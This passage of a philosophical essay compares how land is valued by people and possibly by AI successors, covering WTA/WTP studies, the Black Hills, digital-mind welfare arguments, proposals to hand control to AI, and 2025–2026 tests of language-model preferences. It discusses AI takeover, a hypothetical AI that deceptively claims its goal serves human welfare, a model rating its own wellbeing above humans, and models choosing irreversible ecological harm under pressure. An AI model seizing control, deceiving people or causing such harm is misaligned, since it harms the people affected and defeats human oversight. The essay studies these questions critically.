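Even people who will name a price usually ask far more to give something up than they would pay to get it. In the invented case of the mining valley, the community's willingness to accept was 25 times its willingness to pay. *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* (2002), by John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell, found an average ratio of about 7 across 45 studies. The ratio was about 3 for ordinary private goods and about 10 for public goods and other goods that people don't normally buy.

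Tuba Tunçel and James Hammitt's *A New Meta-Analysis on the WTP/WTA Disparity* (2014) covered 76 studies and found a lower average ratio, about 3.3. It was lower partly because they used the geometric mean, which reduces the influence of a few enormous ratios. For example, the ordinary average of 1 and 25 is 13, while their geometric mean is 5. Tunçel and Hammitt too found larger gaps for environmental goods than for ordinary ones.

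A wide gap between selling and buying prices doesn't by itself show that a good is sacred. *Who's Biased?* (2017), by Eldad Yechiam, Nathaniel Ashby and Thorsten Pachur, examines 35 articles on how people price lotteries. Lottery tickets pay out only money, yet people asked more to sell them than they would pay to buy them. The sellers' prices were also closer than the buyers' to the tickets' average payout, which counts against the view that owners simply exaggerate.

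A person who refuses every offer has no finite willingness to accept, and researchers commonly drop such answers before they calculate a ratio. All these averages therefore describe people who would sell. We can't multiply what the Sioux could pay for the Black Hills by seven and treat the result as their price.

### Low offers, bargaining and incommensurable goods

The simplest explanation of a refusal is that the offer was too low, and this fits some of the evidence. The Sioux leaders of 1875 named a price more than eleven times the government's offer and about four times what a court later thought the Black Hills were worth. They may have chosen an impossible figure as a polite way to say no, but they may also have meant it. People also tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so buyers who judge by what they would pay will often offer too little. But a low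 offer doesn't explain well why the absolutists whom Ginges and colleagues studied reacted worse to a deal with money than to the same deal without it, because adding even a small sum shouldn't make a deal worse.

Refusing can also be a bargaining move, and the Sioux do bargain. The Oglala opposed publishing the trust balance partly because other parties would then bargain harder with them, and their president, Frank Star Comes Out, told Nauman that the tribes would probably discuss ways to settle the claim without selling. But they want land. People bargaining for a larger cheque would normally have named a sum at some point in 46 years. Horowitz and McConnell's review is also evidence against bluffing as a general explanation, since experiments with real goods and money didn't produce smaller gaps than hypothetical questions. The survey respondents in Israel and the Palestinian territories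 also couldn't win a better deal by refusing, though some may have hoped politicians would read the results.

The remaining possibility is that land and money are incommensurable, so that no sum of money matches the loss. This best explains why absolutists rejected money but softened when the other side gave up something sacred. Baron and Leshner's results count against the extreme version, in which people can't trade off sacred things at all. Incommensurability in this sense doesn't rule out comparison, because someone who refuses every sum may simply rank the land above money. A refusal can therefore be evidence against pricing land in money, but it can't show that the two are incomparable.

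A people may refuse for several of these reasons at once. Gonzalez was protecting a legal claim and Thunder Hawk was protecting an identity, while the members who sued in 2009 wanted to accept the money.

Whatever the reason for it, a choice shows what people want or believe in their circumstances, but it doesn't settle how the goods compare. The Sioux are the clearest case. In August 1876 Congress voted to stop feeding them unless they gave up the Black Hills. Those who surrendered to the army that year lost their horses and weapons and depended on government rations to survive. About a tenth of the adult men signed the agreement, although the treaty required three quarters. Their signatures are much better evidence that their families were hungry than that the Black Hills were worth less to them than rations.

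## Whether an AI successor's standard would be only its own

The Yavapai could point out that the people who wanted Orme Dam were no more capable of happiness than the Yavapai were. Humanity might not be able to say the same of an AI successor, an AI system or population that would take control of resources from people. Such a successor could consist of digital minds, which would run on computer hardware and might have welfare of their own. If they got far more welfare than we do from each acre or kilowatt, the case for giving them the world would be much stronger than Locke's argument from English prices or the accelerationists' argument from energy, because nearly everyone cares about welfare.

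### From the utility monster to digital minds

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Utilitarians want to maximize total welfare, so they seem committed to sacrificing everyone to it, which Nozick thought counted against their theory. The monster was easy to dismiss as a fantasy because people tire of most pleasures, and nobody enjoys a tenth dinner as much as a hungry person enjoys the first.

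Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that engineers might build something like the monster. Anyone with enough hardware can copy a program in minutes, whereas a child takes years to raise. A mind on fast hardware could experience many years in one calendar year. Its designers might also give it pleasures more intense than ours, or pleasures that never fade. Shulman and Bostrom call minds with such advantages "super-beneficiaries".

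Nobody knows whether a digital mind would feel anything. If it wouldn't, and welfare consists of feelings, giving it the valley would do it no good. But the argument still holds for someone who multiplies the size of a benefit by its probability. If there is a 1 per cent chance that digital minds get a thousand times as much welfare from a resource as we do, and otherwise they get none, they get ten times as much on average.

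*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) opens with a description of suns heating empty rooms. Bostrom estimated that each century of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies loses the potential for about 10³⁸ human lives, assuming that computers can run human minds. Indian officials used "waste" for land whose users they had overlooked, whereas nobody, as far as we know, is using the energy Bostrom describes. Even so, that energy is wasted only if using it would be better. To judge what is better, Bostrom assumes that the lives would be worth living and that a utilitarian should count each missing life as a loss. Someone who thinks that never existing is not a loss to anyone will see far less waste, or none.

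The argument for replacing humanity repeats one small step. Suppose the resources that keep one happy human alive could instead support ten digital minds, each with a hundred times the human's welfare. Replacing that human would raise both total and average welfare, and the same is true for each human after that. If every step makes the world better, and a series of improvements always ends somewhere better than it began, then the best world has no humans.

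Giving priority to the worse off doesn't stop the series. Prioritarians hold that a gain in welfare matters more the worse off the recipient is. One way to express this is to count the square root of each individual's welfare. A human with a welfare of 1 then counts as 1, and a digital mind with a welfare of 100 counts as 10. Ten such minds count as 100, so the replacement still looks like a large improvement.

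Some philosophers say instead that a change makes the world better only if it makes somebody better off. Creating a happy digital mind doesn't make that mind better off, because it didn't exist before. This blocks the argument, but it doesn't show that replacement would be bad. If the last humans chose not to have children and died of old age, and digital minds then took over, nobody would be worse off. The principle also has trouble with environmental policy. A decision to use up the world's resources changes who meets and has children, so the people who later live in a poorer world would not have existed otherwise, and by this principle the decision isn't worse for them.

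### How much a thousandfold advantage is worth

In 2024 a philosopher proposed group prioritarianism, which blocks the replacement argument without appealing to any value except welfare. It gives priority to worse-off groups instead of worse-off individuals. To apply the theory, we add up each group's welfare, put each total through a function that rises more and more slowly, and then add the results.

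Suppose that x per cent of all resources gives humans x units of welfare, and y per cent gives digital minds 1,000y units. If the function is the square root, we want to maximize √x + √(1,000y), where x + y = 100. At the best division, shifting a little more to either group doesn't raise the total. This is true when y is 1,000 times x, so humans get about 0.1 per cent of the resources.

With a logarithm instead, each group gets half. The logarithm of 1,000y is the logarithm of 1,000 plus the logarithm of y, so the digital minds' advantage adds a fixed amount to the total and doesn't affect the division. The split would be the same if the digital minds were a million times as efficient. The table adds two other functions for comparison.

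| Value given to a group's welfare, w | Humans' share if digital minds are 1,000 times as efficient | Humans' share if they are 10,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| w itself | None | None |
| Square root of w | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Logarithm of w | 50% | 50% |
| Minus 1 divided by w | 97% | 99% |

In the last row, digital minds get less as they become more efficient, because they need so little to do well. An engineer could measure their efficiency perfectly and still not know which row to use. There can be reasons for choosing one row over another. For example, we can ask whether it is fair to give a group less because it needs less. But these reasons are about what matters, and we can't derive them from facts about hardware.

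A tenth of a per cent may be disastrously little or a great deal, depending on the total resources. If the earth can support eight billion people, a thousandth of it supports eight million. In a world with room for only a hundred people, no humans would be left even under the square-root version. Its ideal share for them is a tenth of a person, and replacing the last human still raises the total value slightly, from 315.6 to 316.2. If the resources include other galaxies, however, even 0.01 per cent is far more than humanity has now. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that giving humans that much and digital minds the rest would be almost ideal for a utilitarian, and might be more than 90 per cent as good as possible from an ordinary human point of view. When resources are that plentiful, people with opposed standards may be able to agree on how to divide them.

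Group prioritarianism also depends on how we count groups. If everybody belongs to one group, only total welfare matters and humans get nothing. If each individual is a group, the theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism, which permits replacement. If digital minds form ten equally efficient groups instead of one, the human share under the logarithm falls from a half to one eleventh. A developer could then gain resources for its AIs by dividing them into nations, much as the tobacco company could add a win by splitting income into sales and tax revenue.

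The theory's defender answers that only some ways of sorting individuals matter, roughly those that explain large differences in welfare. We identify these groups partly by asking which divisions of resources seem better. That is a reasonable way to build a theory, but it means the theory can't independently prove that humans deserve a share. Its defender started from the fixed assumption that sacrificing humanity would be wrong, and looked for a welfare standard consistent with it.

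This view is hard to accept in other cases. Suppose a handful of very happy royals live beside an enormous poor population whose lives are barely worth living. If the poor are numerous enough, their total welfare exceeds the royals', so the royals count as the worse-off group. It could then be better to create one more royal with a passable life than to double the welfare of every poor person. Other ways of adding up welfare within each group might avoid this result, but they have their own difficulties.

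### The same resources, ranked in opposite orders

People who agree that only welfare matters, not groups, can still disagree completely about the best use of resources. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) compares several views about populations. On the total view, a population is as good as the sum of its members' welfare. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only if its welfare is above some positive level, and a life below that level makes the world worse, even if the person living it is glad to be alive.

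Suppose some energy could support either a thousand digital minds with a welfare of 2 each or a hundred with a welfare of 10 each, and the critical level is 5. On the total view, the larger population is worth 2,000 and the smaller one 1,000. On the critical-level view, the larger population is worth minus 3,000, because each of its members is 3 below the level, and the smaller one is worth 500. So an AI following the total view would use the energy in a way that a critical-level theorist considers worse than not using it.

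The two sides agree about how many minds there would be and how happy each would be. As Moorhouse and MacAskill point out, people can also disagree about what makes a mind well off. If only conscious experience matters, rich lives of friendship, learning and art could waste resources that might have powered simple machines that feel bliss. If friendship and learning matter in themselves, a universe of bliss machines would lack nearly everything worth having. At present these theories mostly recommend the same things, such as health and education, because those help with almost any aim. They recommend different things when somebody can design minds from scratch.

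Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that, on most plausible views, only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value available. They imagine a future with a hundred billion happy and free people, at peace and with nature restored. Many of us would call that a wonderful use of the solar system. On the total view, it achieves a tiny fraction of the possible value, since even an ideal society filling the Milky Way would use only one of about twenty billion galaxies within reach. Someone who held this view would give up that future for a gamble with a 0.001 per cent chance of the best future and extinction otherwise. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this can seem fanatical.

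They also offer a simple model of how a future could go wrong through a single flaw. The future's value is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth only about 3 per cent of a perfect one. If we average the factors instead, the average future is worth 50 per cent. Multiplying makes sense if freedom is worth nothing to miserable people, and averaging makes sense if each good has value by itself. The facts are again the same, but how much of the future a successor would waste depends on how we combine the factors.

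### What "better" could mean to an AI

In all these comparisons, humans choose the standard and ask how well an AI would do by it. An AI might also judge by a standard of its own. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis, which is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. On this view, a highly intelligent agent could aim at curing disease or only at making paperclips.

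A paperclip-making AI could know more about the valley's soil than any farmer and more about its graves than any priest. If asked for the best use of the land, it might recommend a wire factory. That would be the best use for making paperclips, and the AI need not be mistaken about anything. Its judgement would have a covering value, as Chang requires, but that value, paperclip production, gives the villagers no reason to leave. The AI might also say that the factory was better for human welfare if it had learned that this argument persuades people.

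The orthogonality thesis removes only one reason for trusting an AI's standard, which is that the AI is clever. The thesis is about what is possible, so it doesn't show that actual AIs will have strange goals. It also doesn't show that all goals are equally good, just as the existence of brilliant murderers doesn't show that murder is as good as medicine.

Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, tentatively concludes that it would be worse for a person to seize control of the world than for an AI to do so. Evolution often rewarded our ancestors for selfishness and cruelty, while developers can watch an AI closely in training and reward it for being kind and honest. Davidson therefore expects AIs, on average, to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human does.

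This is a claim that AI would do better by *our* standard. If it is right, a successor's standard wouldn't be only its own. Davidson also gives reasons for doubt. If an AI seized power, its training would have at least partly failed. Future AIs may also learn mostly from automated tasks that reward finishing the job, and could come to care about tidy progress towards goals that have little value for anyone. Which tendencies an AI has is an empirical question, and researchers have begun to measure what current models prefer.

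### Whether a better reasoner would find the right standard

If moral realists are right that there are moral truths, an AI that reasons much better than we do might discover them, just as it might discover new theorems. Its standard would then be its own only in the sense that Pythagoras's theorem was his. Bostrom has compared our best philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they can barely do philosophy at all. An AI might also clear up many disputes that look moral but are about facts, such as what would happen if a country legalised euthanasia.

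*Convergence and Compromise*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives several reasons to doubt that more reflection would bring everyone to the same values. People may agree about health and wealth now only because these are useful for almost anything. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their values may diverge as they do more. Two walkers who start from the same spot are still close together after ten metres in any direction, but after a hundred miles even a small difference in direction leaves them far apart.

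If realism is true, the right view might strike most people as alien, and they might not act on it. Philosophers disagree about whether believing that something is wrong necessarily gives a person some motive to avoid it. Those who think it doesn't can easily imagine an AI that knows the moral truth and keeps making paperclips. Even if it does, an AI that wanted only paperclips would have good reason to avoid any inquiry that might make it want something else, just as some people would rather not hear how much they ought to give to charity.

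According to Forethought, if realism is false, different reasoners face too many open choices to reach the same conclusions. Even two people who become classical utilitarians must still decide which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently. Any method of reflection also requires choices, such as how much to trust first intuitions and how much to value simplicity. Correcting factual errors and contradictions doesn't settle these choices.

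Agreement among AIs would be some evidence for a standard that isn't only their own, but the strength of that evidence depends on how independent the AIs were. If systems from separate civilisations all reached the same ethics, moral realism would look much more plausible. Systems that learned from the same human writing might agree because of that shared source.

### Handing decisions to reflective AIs

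In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that humans should eventually let AIs make most of the important decisions, because AIs could be more virtuous and intelligent than people and quick enough to deal with very rapid change. These AIs should also be ready to revise their values after careful thought, since past societies accepted slavery and torture, and it would be surprising if ours were the first to make no comparable mistake. Neglecting the suffering of wild animals may be one such mistake, and cruelty to digital minds could become a far larger one.

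Under the proposal, humans would need strong evidence before a handover that the AIs weren't hiding other aims, were good at philosophy, and had stable values but were willing to revise them. The AIs would also have to succeed with smaller decisions, such as running a company. Bentham's Bulldog argues about whether to hand over, not when, and would like an early handover to be reversible.

The argument's most ambitious claim is that it holds whether or not there are objective values. If there are, reflective AIs would find and follow them, and if there aren't, the AIs would work out a compromise among the values humans would hold after ideal reflection. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that this compromise would be less than a tenth as valuable as the best world, but that a world not steered by any moral view would be less than a tenth as valuable as the compromise.

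The realist argument needs AIs that discover the moral truth, care about it and can convince us that they do both. Bentham's Bulldog suggests testing AIs' philosophical ability, perhaps by having professional philosophers judge them, and then asking them whether there are moral truths. But philosophers who disagree about population ethics will probably disagree about which AI reasons well about it. The essay compares human control over a wise AI with letting a novice overrule Magnus Carlsen at chess. We know that Carlsen is better because he wins, and beginners and grandmasters agree about what counts as winning. Ethics has no such independent score. We can still test an AI's reasoning on easier questions and examine its arguments, so trust isn't impossible, but the comparison with chess is too favourable.

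The proposal also relies on a strong kind of realism. Bentham's Bulldog says that a true moral claim describes something we should care about, and sets aside versions of realism on which moral facts are only facts about how people use words. If one of those versions is correct, the AI should act as if there were no moral truths to discover. That rule is sensible, but it makes the proposal depend more on the compromise.

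The essay illustrates the compromise with a parliament in which 50 per cent of the members hold the total view, 30 per cent care only about making particular people better off, and 20 per cent hold a critical-level view. If this parliament had to choose between the thousand digital minds and the hundred in the earlier example, the 30 per cent might abstain, since either choice only creates new minds. The total view would then win by 50 votes to 20, and the parliament would choose the thousand, which the critical-level members think is worse than creating no one. If a fifth of the members could veto such a result, the hundred happier minds would win instead. Both rules are compromises, and without objective values no fact makes either one right, so people would have to negotiate which rule to use and who gets a seat. If digital minds can vote and can multiply quickly, they will soon hold a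 majority.

Dividing the universe would settle some of these conflicts. Bentham's Bulldog proposes that humans keep the solar system while reflective AIs direct distant resources to the greatest good. This might satisfy people who care mainly about their own surroundings, but not a critical-level theorist who thinks a distant galaxy full of barely happy minds is a catastrophe. Similarly, an opponent of factory farming wouldn't accept factory farms elsewhere in return for a vegan district.

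Without objective values, the appeal to moral error also becomes weaker. The essay notes that a subjectivist should read "the right set of values" as "whatever my values are". An error is then a failure to do what I would endorse after more thought. Many people care about that and have a reason to want good advice. But if I value humans governing themselves, and would still value it after any amount of thought, handing over the decisions would be a loss for me however wisely the AIs decided. My guess about the worth of the compromise could then be the opposite of the essay's.

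Some people fear that reflection would produce values that are too neat and systematic. Bentham's Bulldog answers that if rationality requires our values to be coherent, we should welcome this result, and if it doesn't, philosophically able AIs won't care much about coherence either. The second claim overlooks the orthogonality thesis. An AI might prize coherence because its training rewarded tidy arguments, even if rationality doesn't require it. On the anti-realist view, nothing outside the AI's training and its own reflection would correct that preference.

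The argument for a handover works differently depending on whether there are moral truths of the strong kind. If there are, a wise AI may have a standard that binds us too. If there aren't, the case depends on what each of us values and on whether we prefer a negotiated compromise to the alternatives. The essay is more persuasive about those alternatives. A future in which careless humans or profit-seeking AIs made vast numbers of digital minds miserable would be terrible by almost any standard. That is a reason to prevent such a future, but it favours a handover only if well-advised human governments couldn't prevent it equally well.

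### Favouring humanity without claiming to be neutral

Humans, like an AI, can be suspected of calling a use "better" only because it serves their own goals. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) cites a press report that in 2015 Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of being a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Musk replied that he was pro-human. Page's complaint has some force, because an argument against AI successors that appeals to "human values" can sound like prejudice if we replace that phrase with "North American values". A utilitarian who counts everyone's welfare equally can't give humans extra weight without a further reason.

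Defenders of AI successors add that everyone alive today will die and be replaced anyway, by people with partly different values. A common reply is that our descendants will share far more with us, through their genes and upbringing, than an arbitrary AI would. This is a good reply to a proposal for arbitrary AIs, but it is less decisive against AIs that learned from human writing and whose developers tried to give them human values, because how much those AIs share with us is a question of fact.

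Other people who favour humanity don't claim that a neutral judge would agree with them. The philosopher Bernard Williams took this position in his essay *The Human Prejudice*. He imagined superior beings who conclude, on good impartial grounds, that the world would be better without us, and thought the question left for a human would be which side to be on. People can care specially about human beings without believing that humans matter more from a neutral standpoint, just as parents prefer their own child without thinking that strangers should.

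The fact that we try to resist some natural preferences, such as the urge many of us have to hurt people who oppose us, shows that partiality has limits but not that it is never justified. A father may spend his savings on his daughter instead of on a needier stranger, but he may not steal a stranger's kidney for her. Similarly, partiality might justify humans in keeping enough of the world to live well, but it would not justify keeping digital minds in misery. It also supports a claim to every galaxy less strongly than a claim to the valley where one's family lives.

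Rights offer a defence that doesn't depend on partiality. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, imagines an advanced alien fleet coming to kill all humans and take the earth. The aliens are conscious and have hopes of their own, but he thinks we should stop them if we can. He asks whether it would have been racist of Native Americans not to want English colonists to wipe them out. He argues that rights to life, liberty and property come before any comparison of merit. Kant defended the hunters' right to their land in much the same way, though he didn't think highly of hunting.

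This defence rules out taking the earth by force, even if the takers would use it better. It doesn't settle who should have resources that nobody holds, or whether humans should create digital minds. Once such minds exist, they may have rights too, and those rights could limit what humans do with the computers that run them.

### Who decides what makes a successor worthy

Some people want to settle the standard in advance by saying what an AI must be like before humans could gladly give way to it. Daniel Faggella, who interviews researchers about the future of intelligence, calls such an AI a "worthy successor". In *Inside the symposium where AI researchers debate creating humanity's 'worthy successor'*, Samuel describes it as an AI so advanced that humanity would willingly cede control to it, and contrasts this with the humanist view that AI should remain a tool for human flourishing. Bentham's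 Bulldog also prefers a worthy successor to what Faggella calls an "eternal hominid kingdom".

People who accept the idea of an AI successor disagree about what would qualify one. The cosmologist Martin Rees makes consciousness the test, as the title of his interview with The Trajectory indicates (*If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*). He regards humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new form of intelligent design. In The Trajectory's *AGI as "Another Kind of Cell" in the Tissue of Life*, the technology executive Emmett Shear pictures advanced AI as a kind of living system, which suggests a place beside other life more than a right to replace it.

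In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander writes that he would be more willing to accept successors that were conscious, that were distinct individuals rather than one hive, and that cared about art, science and philosophy. They would also have to refrain from replacing us by force. He warns that these traits may not arise together by default, since an AI needs physics for almost any goal, including making paperclips, but could do without music.

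Each test reflects something its proposer values. Consciousness has the strongest claim to be more than a personal preference, because without it there may be nobody for whom anything goes well or badly. But it is a very low bar for taking over the world, since the aliens in Alexander's fleet would pass it, and so would a human tyrant. Individuality has a weaker claim. A contented hive might think that separate selves cause most human misery, and we could hardly refute that by saying we like being separate.

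Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, consider a case where humans face extinction anyway and want robots to preserve some of what was valuable about them. They would like the successors to be rational, averse to harming others and inclined to appreciate what humans appreciate. They ask which people the robots should copy, whether criminals should be left out, and who should decide. Since followers of the world's religions and ideologies would never agree, they suggest letting a machine-learning system choose the traits "as neutrally as possible", under the supervision of experts and the world community.

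They admit that both the data and the designers of such a system can be biased, but the difficulty would remain even without bias. A learning system needs a target, and theirs would be the traits that best suit our successors and best reflect "our better angels". A system can search human history for generosity more thoroughly than any committee, but it can't tell generosity from weakness until somebody gives it examples of each or a rule for deciding. The procedure might still be fairer than letting one company choose, but it would be fair by a standard people had already agreed on.

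Companies already make such choices for the AIs they build. Bentham's Bulldog quotes with approval a passage from a document in which the AI company Anthropic describes its hopes for its model Claude. If a true ethics binds all rational agents, Anthropic hopes Claude will be good by that ethics. If not, but humanity's moral traditions would grow towards some privileged consensus, it hopes Claude will be good by that consensus. If neither exists, it hopes Claude will follow the document's own ideals, such as honesty and care for everyone affected, as people committed to those ideals would refine them.

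This is a more careful answer than assuming that one's own values are the true ones. It also makes the final fallback explicit. If there is no true ethics and no consensus, the standard comes from the people who wrote the document. They may have chosen well, and honesty is a much better ideal than paperclips by nearly any human standard. But people who had no part in writing the document could reasonably ask for a say before an AI used it to decide what happens to their land.

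## What tests of present AI models show

Anthropic's document describes the ideals the company hopes Claude will have, but not the standards Claude applies in practice. Since 2025, researchers have tried to identify the standards applied by language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. In most of the studies, the models choose between outcomes. A "preference" in these studies is a pattern in a model's answers, whether or not the model wants anything.

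### Forced choices

For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these descriptions, asked which state of the world each model would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They showed each pair in both orders so that a habit of picking the first option would cancel out.

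They then looked for utilities that would predict the answers. Each outcome gets an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that a model picks x over y is Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model is predicted to pick the outcome with the higher average 84 per cent of the time. Choices are coherent, in the sense that they fit a single ranking, if one set of utilities predicts them well.

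Larger models had more coherent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a circle, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. More capable models also had utilities more similar to each other's.

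Mazeika and colleagues also calculated exchange rates between goods. For each good, they fitted the curve utility = a × ln(N) + b, where N is the amount of the good. Amounts of two goods are worth the same if their curves give them the same utility. Suppose a is 1 for lives in two countries, and b is 2.3 higher for the first country. One life in the first country would then be worth ten in the second, because ln(10) is about 2.3. If the gap were 1.6, one life would be worth only five, so a modest error in the fitted utilities can cause a large error in the exchange rate.

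By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues add that the model may deny preferring one country's people if asked directly.

These figures are alarming, but it is hard to say what they measure. The question doesn't specify a covering value, so a model could be choosing by welfare, by need, or by some association between words unrelated to value. The models also cannot answer that two outcomes are equal, on a par or impossible to compare. Mazeika and colleagues allow in principle that an agent may have no preference between some pairs, but they treat the larger models' greater decisiveness as a sign that those models' preferences are becoming complete. Anyone who must answer "A" or "B" will look fairly decisive, including a herder forced to choose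 between two ways of life.

### Room for "no preference"

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries on two scales. GPT-4o again favoured some countries on the scale with four answers, each leaning one way or the other, but it chose "No preference" for every pair when the other scale offered that as a fifth, middle answer.

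This is a serious problem for the claim that GPT-4o places a low value on American lives, but it doesn't settle the matter. "No preference" is also the safe answer, and it might hide a preference that would affect how the model allocated something scarce. An employer can sincerely report no preference between two groups of applicants and still keep hiring from one. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings instead of fitting curves, so they didn't recalculate the ten-to-one figure. And if GPT-4o does count all lives equally, that is also a standard, which most people would want it to have.

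In other experiments, the researchers asked five models 180 survey questions and varied only the order of the possible answers, or whether the model had to reply with a number or in words. These small changes in format often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in surveys of people.

Wording may affect the strength of a model's answers more than their direction. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compared different prompts about the same scenarios, and they generally gave the same result on whether a value was encouraged, discouraged or neutral. This gives some confidence about whether a model favours honesty, but much less about the exchange rate between honesty and other values, which depends entirely on strength.

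### Retests in 2026

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models compare 50 outcomes, both with no task and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall rankings hardly changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. Most of that agreement is unsurprising, since nearly any model will rank saving a life above receiving money and receiving money above going into debt.

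The finer judgements were less stable. About 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and rankings of human lives and of animals were among the least stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another. Such a change can occur even when the ranking stays the same. If A's utility rises from 2 to 2.4 and B's falls from 1 to 0.5, A still ranks above B but goes from being worth two Bs to nearly five.

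Trhlik and colleagues divided one utility by another instead of comparing amounts on curves, so their study is not an exact retest of the ten-to-one figure. Their method can produce huge shifts when the second utility is close to zero, which makes the median a better guide than the extremes. Still, the amount of money that a model treated as equal to a human life typically varied by a factor of nearly two. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur, compared with none when it had no task.

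Asking a model with no task doesn't reveal its "real" values either, since the results in that condition differed more from the rest than those in any other condition except the Reddit post. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) likewise argues that a model has a range of possible values, which context and reasoning shape, rather than one fixed set. A developer who wanted the graves in the valley to seem to be worth little could ask a model for their price in several contexts and report the lowest.

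Models value even ordinary purchases inconsistently. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found that models' estimates of what flights, flats and hotel rooms are worth to a person could not all come from one set of dollar values.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) test coherence more strictly in *Incoherent Values?*. If a model prefers a clinic that treats a hundred children to a new park, it should also prefer a clinic that treats two hundred. Ajayi and colleagues built 100 "ladders" of this kind, each with seven versions of an outcome from worst to best, and compared every version with the same 30 other statements. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

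Across 16 model settings, the average pass rate was 59.5 per cent, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on, reached 80.1 per cent. The models did understand the ladders. When they compared two versions directly, they picked the better one 97 per cent of the time. Nor did larger models do reliably better, as the three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 show:

| Model, from smallest to largest | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
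|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, since a model that chooses one version ten times out of twenty and the next version nine times fails the whole comparison. The results mostly rose with the quality of the outcome, so the models' answers weren't random. But they give little support to Mazeika and colleagues' conclusion that coherence grows with scale.

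Models did worst on personal freedom and religion, where they passed about 40 per cent of comparisons, and best on the survival of people and other species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models are reproducing real disagreements in their training text. Parity is another possible explanation, because two options may remain on a par after one is slightly improved, as with the farmers' footbridge. Someone forced to choose could then pick a religious freedom over a public health programme, and the programme over a slightly larger version of that freedom, without being wrong about which is better. A test that requires a choice every time can't distinguish this person from someone who is confused.

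Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether the rankings affect anything else a model does. The rankings they fitted for seven models predicted 94 per cent of further choices. They then told each model that if its essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Urging the model to do well produced the better piece 76.8 per cent of the time.

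So a model can rank an outcome highly without working harder for it. This is evidence against the view that hidden goals drive everything a model does. It is less relevant when someone asks a model to decide how to use a valley, because the model may apply a standard consistently without caring about the result, as a judge can without caring who wins the case.

### Choices about nature and resources

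No published test seems to have models rank competing uses of the same land. The closest, *Beyond the greenwash* (Northen and Wang, 2026), tests whether models will cause irreversible ecological harm for a near-term gain. Each scenario has at least one option that is good for both people and nature and at least one that does permanent damage. The researchers then add pressure in six steps, including a performance target, an order to treat one metric as the only goal, and a threat to decommission the model.

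The researchers began with a version of Qwen, Alibaba's AI model, which chose the irreversible harm about 25 per cent of the time on average across the six steps. They trained three copies further on documents about how people, nature and AI systems depend on each other for their welfare. These copies chose the harm between 0.4 and 8.6 per cent of the time, and the most heavily trained copy chose it most often.

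In another test, the models had instructions to talk warmly about sustainability but let the short-term business figure decide. The original model chose the harmful option 97 per cent of the time, while the most robust copy did so about 7 per cent of the time. The original model's warm words were therefore a poor guide to its choices. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026), which studied models' environmental attitudes, also warns that people can manipulate what models recommend.

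Northen and Wang trained the copies they tested, and they keep the scenarios secret so that future models can't learn them, which makes their results hard to check. Their reports also leave the state of other models unclear. *Teach reality, not ethics* (2026), a companion paper, reports that about twenty models expressed strong concern for nature but chose the harmful option in most of the hardest irreversible cases. Northen and Wang report that the best of 21 models now choose that option so rarely that the test barely distinguishes them.

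The researchers also decided in advance which option was right. That is reasonable for testing whether a model keeps to a standard under pressure, but it leaves out the difficulty in most land disputes, where no option is good for everybody. A model that never destroys a wetland to meet a quarterly target might still have no defensible way to choose between a wetland and a hospital.

Asking a model about its preferences may not reveal how it will treat a shared resource. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to questions to predict their choices in games that affected money and the environment. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own earnings. For the environment, the size of the error varied by game and model.

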